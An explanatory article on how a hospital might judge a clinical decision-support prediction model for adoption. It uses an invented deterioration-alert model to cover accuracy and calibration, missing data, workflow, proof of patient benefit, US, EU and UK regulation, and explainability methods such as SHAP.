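# Judging a clinical decision-support algorithm for adoption: explainability, missing data, workflow fit and proof of benefit

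## Why an accurate model can still be refused

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Some of it is simple, such as a warning that two prescribed drugs interact. The more contested kind uses a prediction model to estimate the probability of a condition or event from a patient's data. The model may be a formula or an algorithm that has learned from past records. One model might estimate the chance that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another the chance of a heart attack within ten years.

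Researchers produce many clinical prediction models. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews that found 263 in obstetrics and 606 related to covid-19. It also cites a review of 363 models for cardiovascular disease, which found it unclear whether most were useful. This was because the published work had methodological faults and gaps in reporting, and too few teams had tested the models on outside data or studied what happened when clinicians used them.

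Three parties can turn a model down. A clinician can silently ignore its output. A regulator can refuse to let a company market the software as a medical device. A health system, meaning the hospital or whoever pays for its care, can decline to buy the model or switch it off after a bad year. Approval from one does not bind the others, so a nurse may still ignore alerts from a model that a regulator has authorised. Clinicians also have a personal stake because, as *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) notes, the law has not fully settled who is liable when an AI-supported decision injures a patient.

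### What the accuracy figures measure

One invented hospital is enough to show the usual measures. It admits 10,000 patients a year, and 500 of them deteriorate during their stay, meaning that they become suddenly and dangerously worse. The hospital is considering a model that estimates each patient's risk of deterioration and alerts the ward when the estimate reaches 10%. That cut-off is the alert threshold. A year of use would look like this:

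| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,300 | 8,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it does not flag, here 8,300 of 9,500, or about 87%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 300 of 1,500, or 20%. So four alerts in five are false, and the model still misses 200 deteriorating patients. Accuracy in the usual sense, the percentage of correct calls, is nearly useless for a rare event, because this model gets 86% of patients right while a program that never flagged anybody would get 95%.

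PPV depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose a second hospital installs the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 1% of its patients deteriorate. Among 10,000 admissions the model now finds 60 of the 100 true cases and raises about 1,250 false alarms, and PPV falls below 5%. The threshold matters too. A lower one catches more of the missed patients at the price of more false alarms, and somebody has to judge how many needless checks one caught deterioration is worth. (Net benefit, a measure that subtracts weighted false positives from true ones, puts that judgement into a number.)

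Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it does not depend on a single threshold. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

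Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a hundred patients each get a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should deteriorate. Efthimiou and colleagues insist on checking both properties, because a model can have either one without the other. The arithmetic is easy to see in a simplified version of the invented model, with two inputs:

log-odds = −4 + 0.5 × lactate + 0.04 × (heart rate − 80)

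Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The laboratory reports it in millimoles per litre. The log-odds is ln(risk / (1 − risk)), so the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A typical patient, with a lactate of 2 and a heart rate of 80, has a log-odds of −4 + 1 + 0 = −3, which is a risk of 4.7%. At the same lactate, a heart rate of 101 raises the risk to just over 10% and triggers an alert.

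If the constant changes from −4 to −3, every patient keeps the same place in the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. However, the typical patient's risk rises to 11.9%, and alerts go off for ordinary patients throughout the hospital. A vendor who reported only the AUROC would hide this fault.

Accuracy figures also depend on whose data they come from. A model usually performs better on the patients it learned from than on new ones, sometimes much better. Efthimiou and colleagues therefore ask for external validation, which is a test on new data, ideally by researchers who had no part in building the model. The Epic sepsis model, a commercial hospital alert, did far worse in an outside evaluation than its vendor had reported.

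### What the figures leave open

Even if the hypothetical model passed an external test and every number above is correct, the hospital would still not know enough to accept it.

A nurse who receives an alert reading "31%" from the two-input model can check it. The patient's lactate is 4 and the heart rate is 110, which add 1 and 1.2 to the log-odds compared with the typical patient. If the heart rate came from a loose sensor, the nurse can discount it. A model with hundreds of inputs and no readable formula is a black box, meaning that its user cannot inspect or follow how it gets from inputs to output, so the nurse could not make these checks. *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine*, a 2019 review, gives the example of a system that prints only "Sepsis detected" and a severity score of 20. A human colleague who reported only this would be failing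 to communicate, because the report leaves out which vital signs and laboratory results had changed, which were worsening fastest and whether treatment had made any difference.

Papers disagree about whether this is a reason to refuse a model. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, concedes that the pragmatic answer is often to use a black box that works. It objects that black boxes fail silently, so a hospital can move one to a different population and see nothing wrong until a patient comes to harm. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) argues that clinicians can appraise a black box much as they appraise a treatment trial, by looking at how the developers built and tested it and whether their own patients resemble the ones in the data. That seems right for the decision to adopt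 a model, but it helps less with a single alert, because good average results do not reveal that a particular reading came from a loose sensor. The hospital's first criterion is therefore that staff can check an individual output against the patient.

The model also needs a lactate value, which requires a blood test that many patients will not have had. Suppose nobody had sent a sample for the patient with the 31% risk. If the software treats the missing value as zero, the calculated risk is 5.7% and no alert goes off. If it fills in the typical value of 2, the risk is 14% and the alert goes off. If it doesn't calculate a risk, staff get no alert and may assume the patient is at low risk. The sensitivity of 60% holds only under the rule the developers used, and only if lactate is missing about as often on the ward as it was in their data. Other models have similar problems. Efthimiou and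 colleagues cite a review of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, 44 of which included predictors that primary care and ordinary hospitals are unlikely to measure. Before accepting the model, the hospital needs to know, and to have tested, what happens to the output when a value is missing, late or wrong.

Even a good prediction changes nothing if nobody is responsible for acting on it. The model would produce about four alerts a day across the hospital, fewer than one of them correct. Someone who already has other work must see each alert, go to the bedside and know what to do there. The hospital should therefore ask for a named role, time to respond and an agreed response before the software goes live.

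Even a prompt response to a correct alert may not help the patient. Doctors will already be treating some of the 300 correctly flagged patients when the alert arrives, and others will get worse whatever anyone does. The table is consistent with the model helping most of the 300 or none of them. It is also consistent with some harm, since 1,200 false alarms draw staff away from other patients. Only a comparison of care with and without the alerts can show whether they do more good than harm, and evidence of that kind is the fourth criterion.

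Cost comes last because judging value for money depends on knowing how much patients benefit. The hospital would pay for the licence, for connecting the software to the records system, and for staff time for 1,500 checks. It has to compare that cost with the health that patients gain, and the accuracy figures include no estimate of that gain.

### Would a much better model settle it?

The invented model is mediocre by design, and a really good one might make these questions less pressing. The best recent test of that is MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. Microsoft's researchers published their study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside the company's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO gives a diagnosis, whereas a deterioration alert gives a probability, but a hospital would have to ask much the same questions about both.

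Microsoft's diagnostic tool works through a case in steps, simulating a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask about the patient's history, what matters in the physical examination and which tests to order. It revises its working diagnosis as results come in, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Earlier comparisons between AI and doctors mostly used multiple-choice questions, which present all the information at the start. Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, objected to those tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

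In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier account of the project, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned published case reports into simulated encounters to get closer to clinical practice. The doctor or AI system sees a short opening description and must ask for everything else. A second language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it.

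EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the figures from the *Science* version. On 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version that Microsoft tuned for cost still diagnosed 81% of the complex cases correctly, with estimated testing costs less than half those of the comparison systems.

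Weak reasoning about written cases is therefore unlikely to be what keeps such a system out of a hospital. The study compared the system with individual physicians, but a hospital would normally call in specialists for one of these 304 cases, so the system's advantage over real care is probably smaller than the gap in scores. The study's design has larger limits than this.

The simulation has no equivalent of the missing lactate. In the version that Nori and colleagues describe, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result when someone orders a test that the original case report does not mention, so no sample gets lost and no result arrives after the decision. Unlike the patients on a ward, all 304 complex cases have a difficult diagnosis to find. Because they include no healthy or trivially ill patients, they cannot yield a false-alarm rate, and 83% is not comparable with a PPV. Nobody treated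 a patient based on the answers. As EconoTimes points out, the simulation did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes, and its cost estimates are not savings that a hospital has seen.

Coverage of such studies tends to overlook the difference between the task tested and clinical practice. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the claim, in a press release about a different *Science* study, that an AI system had beaten doctors in emergency room decisions. The system had offered a blinded second opinion on the possible diagnoses. It had made no decisions in real time and managed no patients.

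Microsoft next plans to study MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it has given no start date. Patients there will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The Express Tribune describes the task as triage in the emergency department's waiting rooms. This should be a much harder test, because real patients will give vague answers and some of their results will be missing. But as described in published accounts, the study would test the system's accuracy without showing whether patients fare better when doctors have its advice.

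### An early list of requirements

In a short 2018 article in *JAMA*, Edward Shortliffe and Martín Sepúlveda set out what decision support needs besides accuracy. In the 1970s, Shortliffe had built MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics. It did as well as infectious disease specialists in a blinded evaluation but never entered routine use.

Their list has six items. Users must be able to understand the basis for any advice, which rules out black boxes. The software must save time and fit the working day of a busy clinic. It should be simple enough to use without much training. It should address questions that clinicians have. It should offer advice respectfully, to help experts rather than replace them. It also needs rigorous published evidence that it is safe, valid and reliable.

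*Transparent decision support for mechanical ventilation using visualization of clinical preferences*, which discusses their requirements, distinguishes between showing clinicians a patient's state and showing them the decision, including its competing goals and the compromise each ventilator setting makes between them. An output of "31%" alone shows only the patient's state.

The six items on the 2018 list cover most of the invented hospital's questions, but not those about missing data and value for money. A hospital that used only this list could accept a model without asking about either.

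## What regulators ask for, and what their authorisation proves

A vendor should already hold the evidence the law requires, so it helps to know which rules apply before asking for more. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support that counts as a medical device. A separate office sets rules for certified electronic health records, which contain many prediction models. European and British rules also depend on whether software counts as a device, but they have no exemption for decision support quite like the American one.

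### The four American criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of device regulation. The FDA explains how it reads that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, although the statute behind it is. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

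1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or sensor, or a pattern of such signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on it.

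The line between medical information and a pattern depends largely on how often someone takes a measurement. A single blood glucose result is information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Software that analyses routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters is generally exempt, while software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings is generally a device.

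Under Criterion 3, the FDA expects exempt software to offer options rather than one specific answer. However, it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. One of its examples is a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. This concession does not apply if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

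### What independent review requires

Criterion 4 matters most to a hospital because it covers much of what staff would need to check an output. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, user and patients. It should also list the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what data quality the software needs.

The vendor should also explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of validation studies. The explanation should let a clinician judge whether the patients in the data resemble those on the ward, and whether the developers kept their validation data separate from their development data. It should also identify patient groups in whom the algorithm is untested or its performance varies widely. The FDA applies these expectations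 to complex and proprietary software too.

Other recommendations are that the output include relevant information about the individual patient and disclose missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. For the patient in the invented hospital who had no lactate result, software that filled in the typical value of 2 and displayed "14%" without comment would not follow the last recommendation, because the nurse could not tell that the calculation used an assumed value.

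In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the labelling identifies the intended use, users and patients. The FDA still classes the product as a device because clinicians cannot tell which items in the record it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A large training set and a summary of performance are therefore not enough to avoid that classification. The FDA does not prescribe a method for identifying the influential variables, so it is unclear what a vendor should do when a model has no readable formula.

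No amount of disclosure will exempt software meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision. The FDA reasons that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also expects urgency to worsen automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because a machine made it. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA has moved this restriction from criterion 3, where its 2022 guidance placed it, to criterion 4 without changing its approach to urgent decisions. The FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

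### Classifying the deterioration model

The invented model's two inputs, lactate and heart rate, are probably both medical information if a nurse takes the heart rate on an occasional round. If the software instead analyses hourly readings, those readings form a pattern and the model fails criterion 1.

The hospital's alert is a device in either case. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses recorded patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alert a professional. They also include software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. Both support time-critical decisions, as the hospital's alert does.

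The model's readable formula does not change this, because a nurse responding to an alert may not have time to check the calculation. The hospital would have a better case for exemption if it dropped the alert and used the estimate only for non-urgent planning. Even then, it could not be certain of exemption, because the definition is missing.

The hospital should therefore ask the vendor of any deterioration alert for its FDA authorisation, and check that the authorised use matches the use planned for the ward. A vendor who claims an exemption should explain in writing how the product meets each criterion.

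### What clearance involves

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new product less safe or effective or raise different questions about its safety. The other two routes are De Novo review, for new kinds of device of low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, the strictest route, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of 691 AI devices the FDA had authorised by July 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

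The vendor of the invented model might choose as its predicate an older program that alerts wards based on vital signs. The vendor could then test both on stored records and show that the new model detects deterioration at least as well. The older program may have obtained clearance by comparison with an even older one. Each step can be reasonable even if no one has compared patients whose nurses received alerts with patients whose nurses did not.

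A 510(k) clearance has some value because it means the FDA examined the company's case and accepted the product as equivalent to its predicate for a stated use. It does not establish that the model will keep its 60% sensitivity in another hospital, or that anyone will be healthier because of it.

### How often companies test patient outcomes

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tried to count the devices with stronger evidence in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). For every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025, they searched the agency's 510(k) summaries for links to registered trials and searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for publications. They counted an outcome as patient-centred only if it directly reflected survival, safety, well-being or the ability to function, so a better AUROC or a faster workflow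 did not count.

| Stage of evidence | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, meaning a measure that stands in for patients' health. Twenty-five had 500 participants or fewer, and companies sponsored 32. Only nine reported any results for subgroups such as women or older patients. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

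The figure of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open every FDA summary in full, did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and could not see evidence that companies keep private. Their breakdown also lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the count cannot show that AI is worse than the rest of the device market. Even so, only an enormous undercount would change the main result that a buyer should not expect a cleared product to come with public evidence of better outcomes. A device could also be one of the three without having worked, because the classification depends on which outcomes were measured, whatever the results.

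Public summaries of cleared devices often lack more basic facts. A separate review of the summaries for the 691 devices found that 47% did not report a study design and 96% included no demographic information about the patients. Only 24% reported sensitivity, and only 6% reported PPV. The hospital would need both figures, and the rate of the event, to fill in the table for the invented model. Companies may have given the FDA more than appears in the summaries, so the hospital should ask for the full validation report before concluding that the company never did the work.

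Missing data can also make a reported figure misleading. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a 2026 review, explains that if a model discards low-quality data, its developers must analyse how this affects the results, because the discarded cases may be the hard ones. Suppose the invented software gave no score to patients without a lactate result, and 100 of the 200 deteriorating patients it missed were in that group. If the vendor excluded those 100, it could report a sensitivity of 75% (300 out of 400), although the software finds only 60% of deteriorating patients (300 out of 500).

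### What recalls reveal

Recalls give some indication of what happens after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general.

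Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Wider sales could also explain this pattern, because more users will find more faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

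A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between validation and recall. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. The unadjusted recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without. The gap was much smaller in a model that allowed for other differences. For a typical radiology product combining hardware and software, with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

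Standalone software had a recall rate of 2.1%, compared with 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware. That is mildly reassuring about the invented model, but a recall usually requires someone to notice a fault, so an alert that works as designed but never changes a patient's care won't be recalled. Ren and colleagues also found that the most commonly reported problems among recalled products involved how people used the device, which is a reason to ask for usability evidence as well as accuracy figures.

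### The argument over asking for more

The FDA has been moving towards lighter regulation. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte says in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that the January guidance lets more products reach the market without FDA review, in line with the agency's aim of getting products to market faster and used more widely.

There is a reasonable case for this. Delaying a product that works also harms patients. A trial of hospital software has to run during live clinical work, connect to several different records systems and include staff training. As Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge, the company may have replaced the version under test by the time the trial ends. A good result in one hospital would not show that the product works in another with different patients and staffing, so some testing has to happen locally whatever the FDA requires. Recalls are also uncommon. In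 the study by Lee and colleagues, about 97% of devices had not been recalled after a year.

The case against rests mainly on incentives. Investors reward a young company for obtaining clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps patients. Once the product is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a trial that might show no benefit. Local testing does not fully replace such a trial, because most hospitals have too few patients and research staff to detect a modest effect on their own.

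Some proposals fall between these positions. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company produces confirmatory data. Abulibdeh and colleagues want tests on diverse stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a multicentre trial afterwards with at least 2,000 patients and patient-centred endpoints.

An expiring clearance seems the better answer to the incentive problem, because it allows early use while giving the company a reason to finish the trial. Fixed sample sizes are harder to defend. In the invented hospital, 5% of patients deteriorate, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have about 50 cases in the group without alerts. That is enough to detect a halving of the rate reasonably reliably, but detecting a fall to 4%, which would still be well worth having, would take more than 13,000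 patients in total.

### Disclosure in American health records

Many prediction models come built into electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software, and more than 96% of American hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users access to 31 "source attributes", a set of facts often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to have access, on the screen or through a link, to a plain-language description of the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and the data used to train and test it. Other attributes covered who had funded the tool, how well it performed and how its developer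 would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

ONC has now withdrawn these requirements. Its proposed successor rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule of October 2026 cuts only 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removes the model card, and the source-attribute and risk-management requirements both end on 28 December 2026.

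Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance was costly, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the important readers were the hospital committees that choose, buy and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside.

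That objection seems right. A nurse responding to an alert has little use for a description of the training data, but a committee cannot judge the model without one. After 28 December the hospital will have to obtain this information by contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises asking for it again with every model update. A vendor that claims its product is exempt from device regulation has a further reason to cooperate, because the exemption depends on letting clinicians review the basis for the product's recommendations. If the vendor cannot describe its inputs, development data and validation, the hospital should doubt the exemption too.

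### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software intended for diagnosis, prediction or prognosis in individual patients is generally a device. Its risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, so the invented model would probably need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after launch. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis and improvements in how clinicians manage patients, so a manufacturer can sometimes satisfy the regulation without a trial showing that patients live longer or recover better.

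The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need this outside assessment. Developers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and hospitals must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee the system must be able to override it and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital should confirm the date in force before relying on the Act in a contract.

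In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces device regulations from 2002 that derive from older EU law. The regulations require a clinical evaluation but do not specifically require an AI output to be explained. Stricter rules on tracking and reporting problems after sale took effect in June 2025.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), by contrast, advises the health service on what is worth using. Meeting its Evidence Standards Framework is not a legal condition of sale. For software that guides diagnosis or treatment, NICE asks for studies showing benefit against current UK care, evidence from real use, and an economic analysis that it can compare with its cost thresholds. This evidence is closer to what the invented hospital needs than anything in the device rules.

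The table compares these requirements. "Explanation" includes information about the model as a whole as well as reasons for a single output.

| Authority and rule | Explanation | Data quality | Usability | Proof of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, exempt software | Yes, clinicians must be able to review the basis | Recommends stating input requirements and disclosing missing or faulty values | Testing in some cases | No |
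| FDA, 510(k) device | No general duty to explain each output | Depends on the device and its claims | Depends on the risk of use errors | Not usually, since equivalence is enough |
| ONC, until 28 December 2026 | Yes, about the model | Description of training and test data | Not among the source attributes | Performance figures only |
| ONC, from 28 December 2026 | No model card | No model card | No model card | No |
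| EU device and AI law | Yes, once the AI Act duties apply | Yes, once the AI Act duties apply | Yes, to reduce use errors | Clinical evaluation, not always a trial of outcomes |
| MHRA | No specific duty for AI outputs | Through general safety and performance rules | Yes, to reduce use errors | Clinical evaluation, not always a trial of outcomes |
| NICE framework (not a legal condition of sale) | Asks about professional oversight and communication with users | Yes, good data practice | Yes, acceptability to users | Yes, against current UK care |

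## Why unexplained outputs are refused, and what explanations can show

Clinical decision-support software falls outside American device regulation only if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. Many clinicians want this from any model, regulated or not. They want it for several reasons, and an explanation that addresses one may not address the others.

### What clinicians object to

Clinicians worry that they cannot catch errors made by a black-box model. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute-care staff, 79% of survey respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, and only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. Two of the studies in a 2025 rapid review, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reported that explanations become more important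 when the model's output conflicts with the clinician's judgment.

A doctor who acts on a model's advice may also have to justify the decision to the patient or, if things go badly, to a court. *Who moved my scan?* (2025) treats explainability as partly a question of liability, and says opacity may make it harder to tell a patient what the model has predicted. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) warns that opacity can also weaken informed consent. In a 2026 study of HIV care, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, prescribers were more likely than support staff to describe their hesitancy in terms of authority and liability.

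Clinicians also need to judge whether the output suits the particular patient. Suppose a patient in the invented hospital has just had a large dose of salbutamol, an asthma drug that can raise heart rate and lactate. A nurse who knows the formula can see that it has no term for the drug, so the alert may overstate the risk. With a black box, the nurse cannot tell whether the model already accounts for the drug. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the same difficulty in American courts. COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that they have to take it into account themselves.

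Surveys tend not to separate these reasons. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), a survey of 941 American academic physicians, 18% of those who answered the question were not adopting AI. Their most common reasons were insufficient understanding of AI (58%) and distrust of its accuracy (56%). "Insufficient understanding" could mean that they wanted explanations of individual outputs, or only that nobody had trained them. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (2026) asked a more specific question in Romania, and 88% of respondents said they would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify. People may act on an alert differently from how they answer a survey, so researchers have tested responses to alerts in separate experiments.

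The most detailed evidence on hospital alerts comes from interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed them a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three main factors behind each alert. Two explanation methods had each produced a list of factors. For one patient, the top factor on the first list matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but nothing on the second list did.

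This disagreement bothered the clinicians less than one might expect. They would assess the patient anyway, and six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for initial trust, especially among junior staff, and less as people gain experience with a tool.

That conclusion needs some caution. None of the 14 reported having used AI-driven decision support, so it rests on what they expected to happen, and nobody tracked their trust over time. Every alert in the exercise was also correct, whereas four in five are false in the invented hospital. The interviews therefore provide little evidence of how staff would respond to a persuasive explanation of a false alarm.

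### Errors that inspection exposed

Experience gives good reason to worry about hidden errors. In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks, which are black boxes, did best. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of formula the invented model uses. However, another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

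The pattern was real, as *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied them that care. The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma but had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

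Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a generalised additive model. This model calculates the log-odds by adding values from a separate curve for each input and a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma effect appeared as a graph that a doctor could see and remove. So did a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these two effects, which may have the same cause as the asthma effect. The readable model also had the highest AUROC of the five methods compared, although the scores ranged only from 0.843 to 0.857.

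In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, a more recent example, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) trained a model to predict death in hospital from all the charted events, laboratory results and fluid outputs of more than 20,000 intensive care patients, without selecting variables by hand. Its AUROC reached 0.85 after 48 hours. The strongly predictive entries included a visit by a priest, instructions about resuscitation and the assignment of consent to a next of kin.

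Staff and families often do these things because they already expect a death. The model's predictions therefore partly reflected the clinicians' own judgement, and its AUROC probably overstates what it could add to their knowledge. Abgrall and colleagues point out that its predictions could also go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. They describe similar shortcuts in models for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays, some of which relied on how the patient was positioned or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image.

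Inspection supplied only the clue in these cases. Somebody with clinical knowledge still had to recognise that the pattern was dangerous.

### How the methods work

Some models need no separate explanation because users can read the calculation. These include additive models, short lists of if-then rules, and scoring systems that add up whole-number points. But even these models can be too large to take in as a whole. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and explained each prediction by showing the six terms that added most to that patient's risk.

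For a black box, a vendor has to supply a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has run. **Feature attribution** divides a prediction among the inputs. A common method is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from a baseline prediction, switches the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. (With many inputs, software usually has to approximate this.)

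Take a patient in the invented hospital with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 105. The baseline is the typical patient, with a lactate of 2, a heart rate of 80, a log-odds of −3 and a risk of 4.7%. The extra lactate adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the log-odds, and the extra 25 beats a minute add 0.04 × 25 = 1. The total is −1, which is a risk of 26.9%. Order makes no difference here because the formula simply adds the two terms. It does matter if the software reports percentage points of risk:

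| Order of switching | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 7.2 points | 15.0 points |
| Heart rate first | 15.0 points | 7.2 points |
| Average (SHAP) | 11.1 points | 11.1 points |

This tells the nurse which readings to check, but it does not show that either reading is right. If a loose sensor produced the 105, heart rate still gets its +1. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* also notes that attribution does not identify a cause of illness. The patient's heart may be racing because of an infection, and a drug that slowed it would lower the model's estimate without treating the infection.

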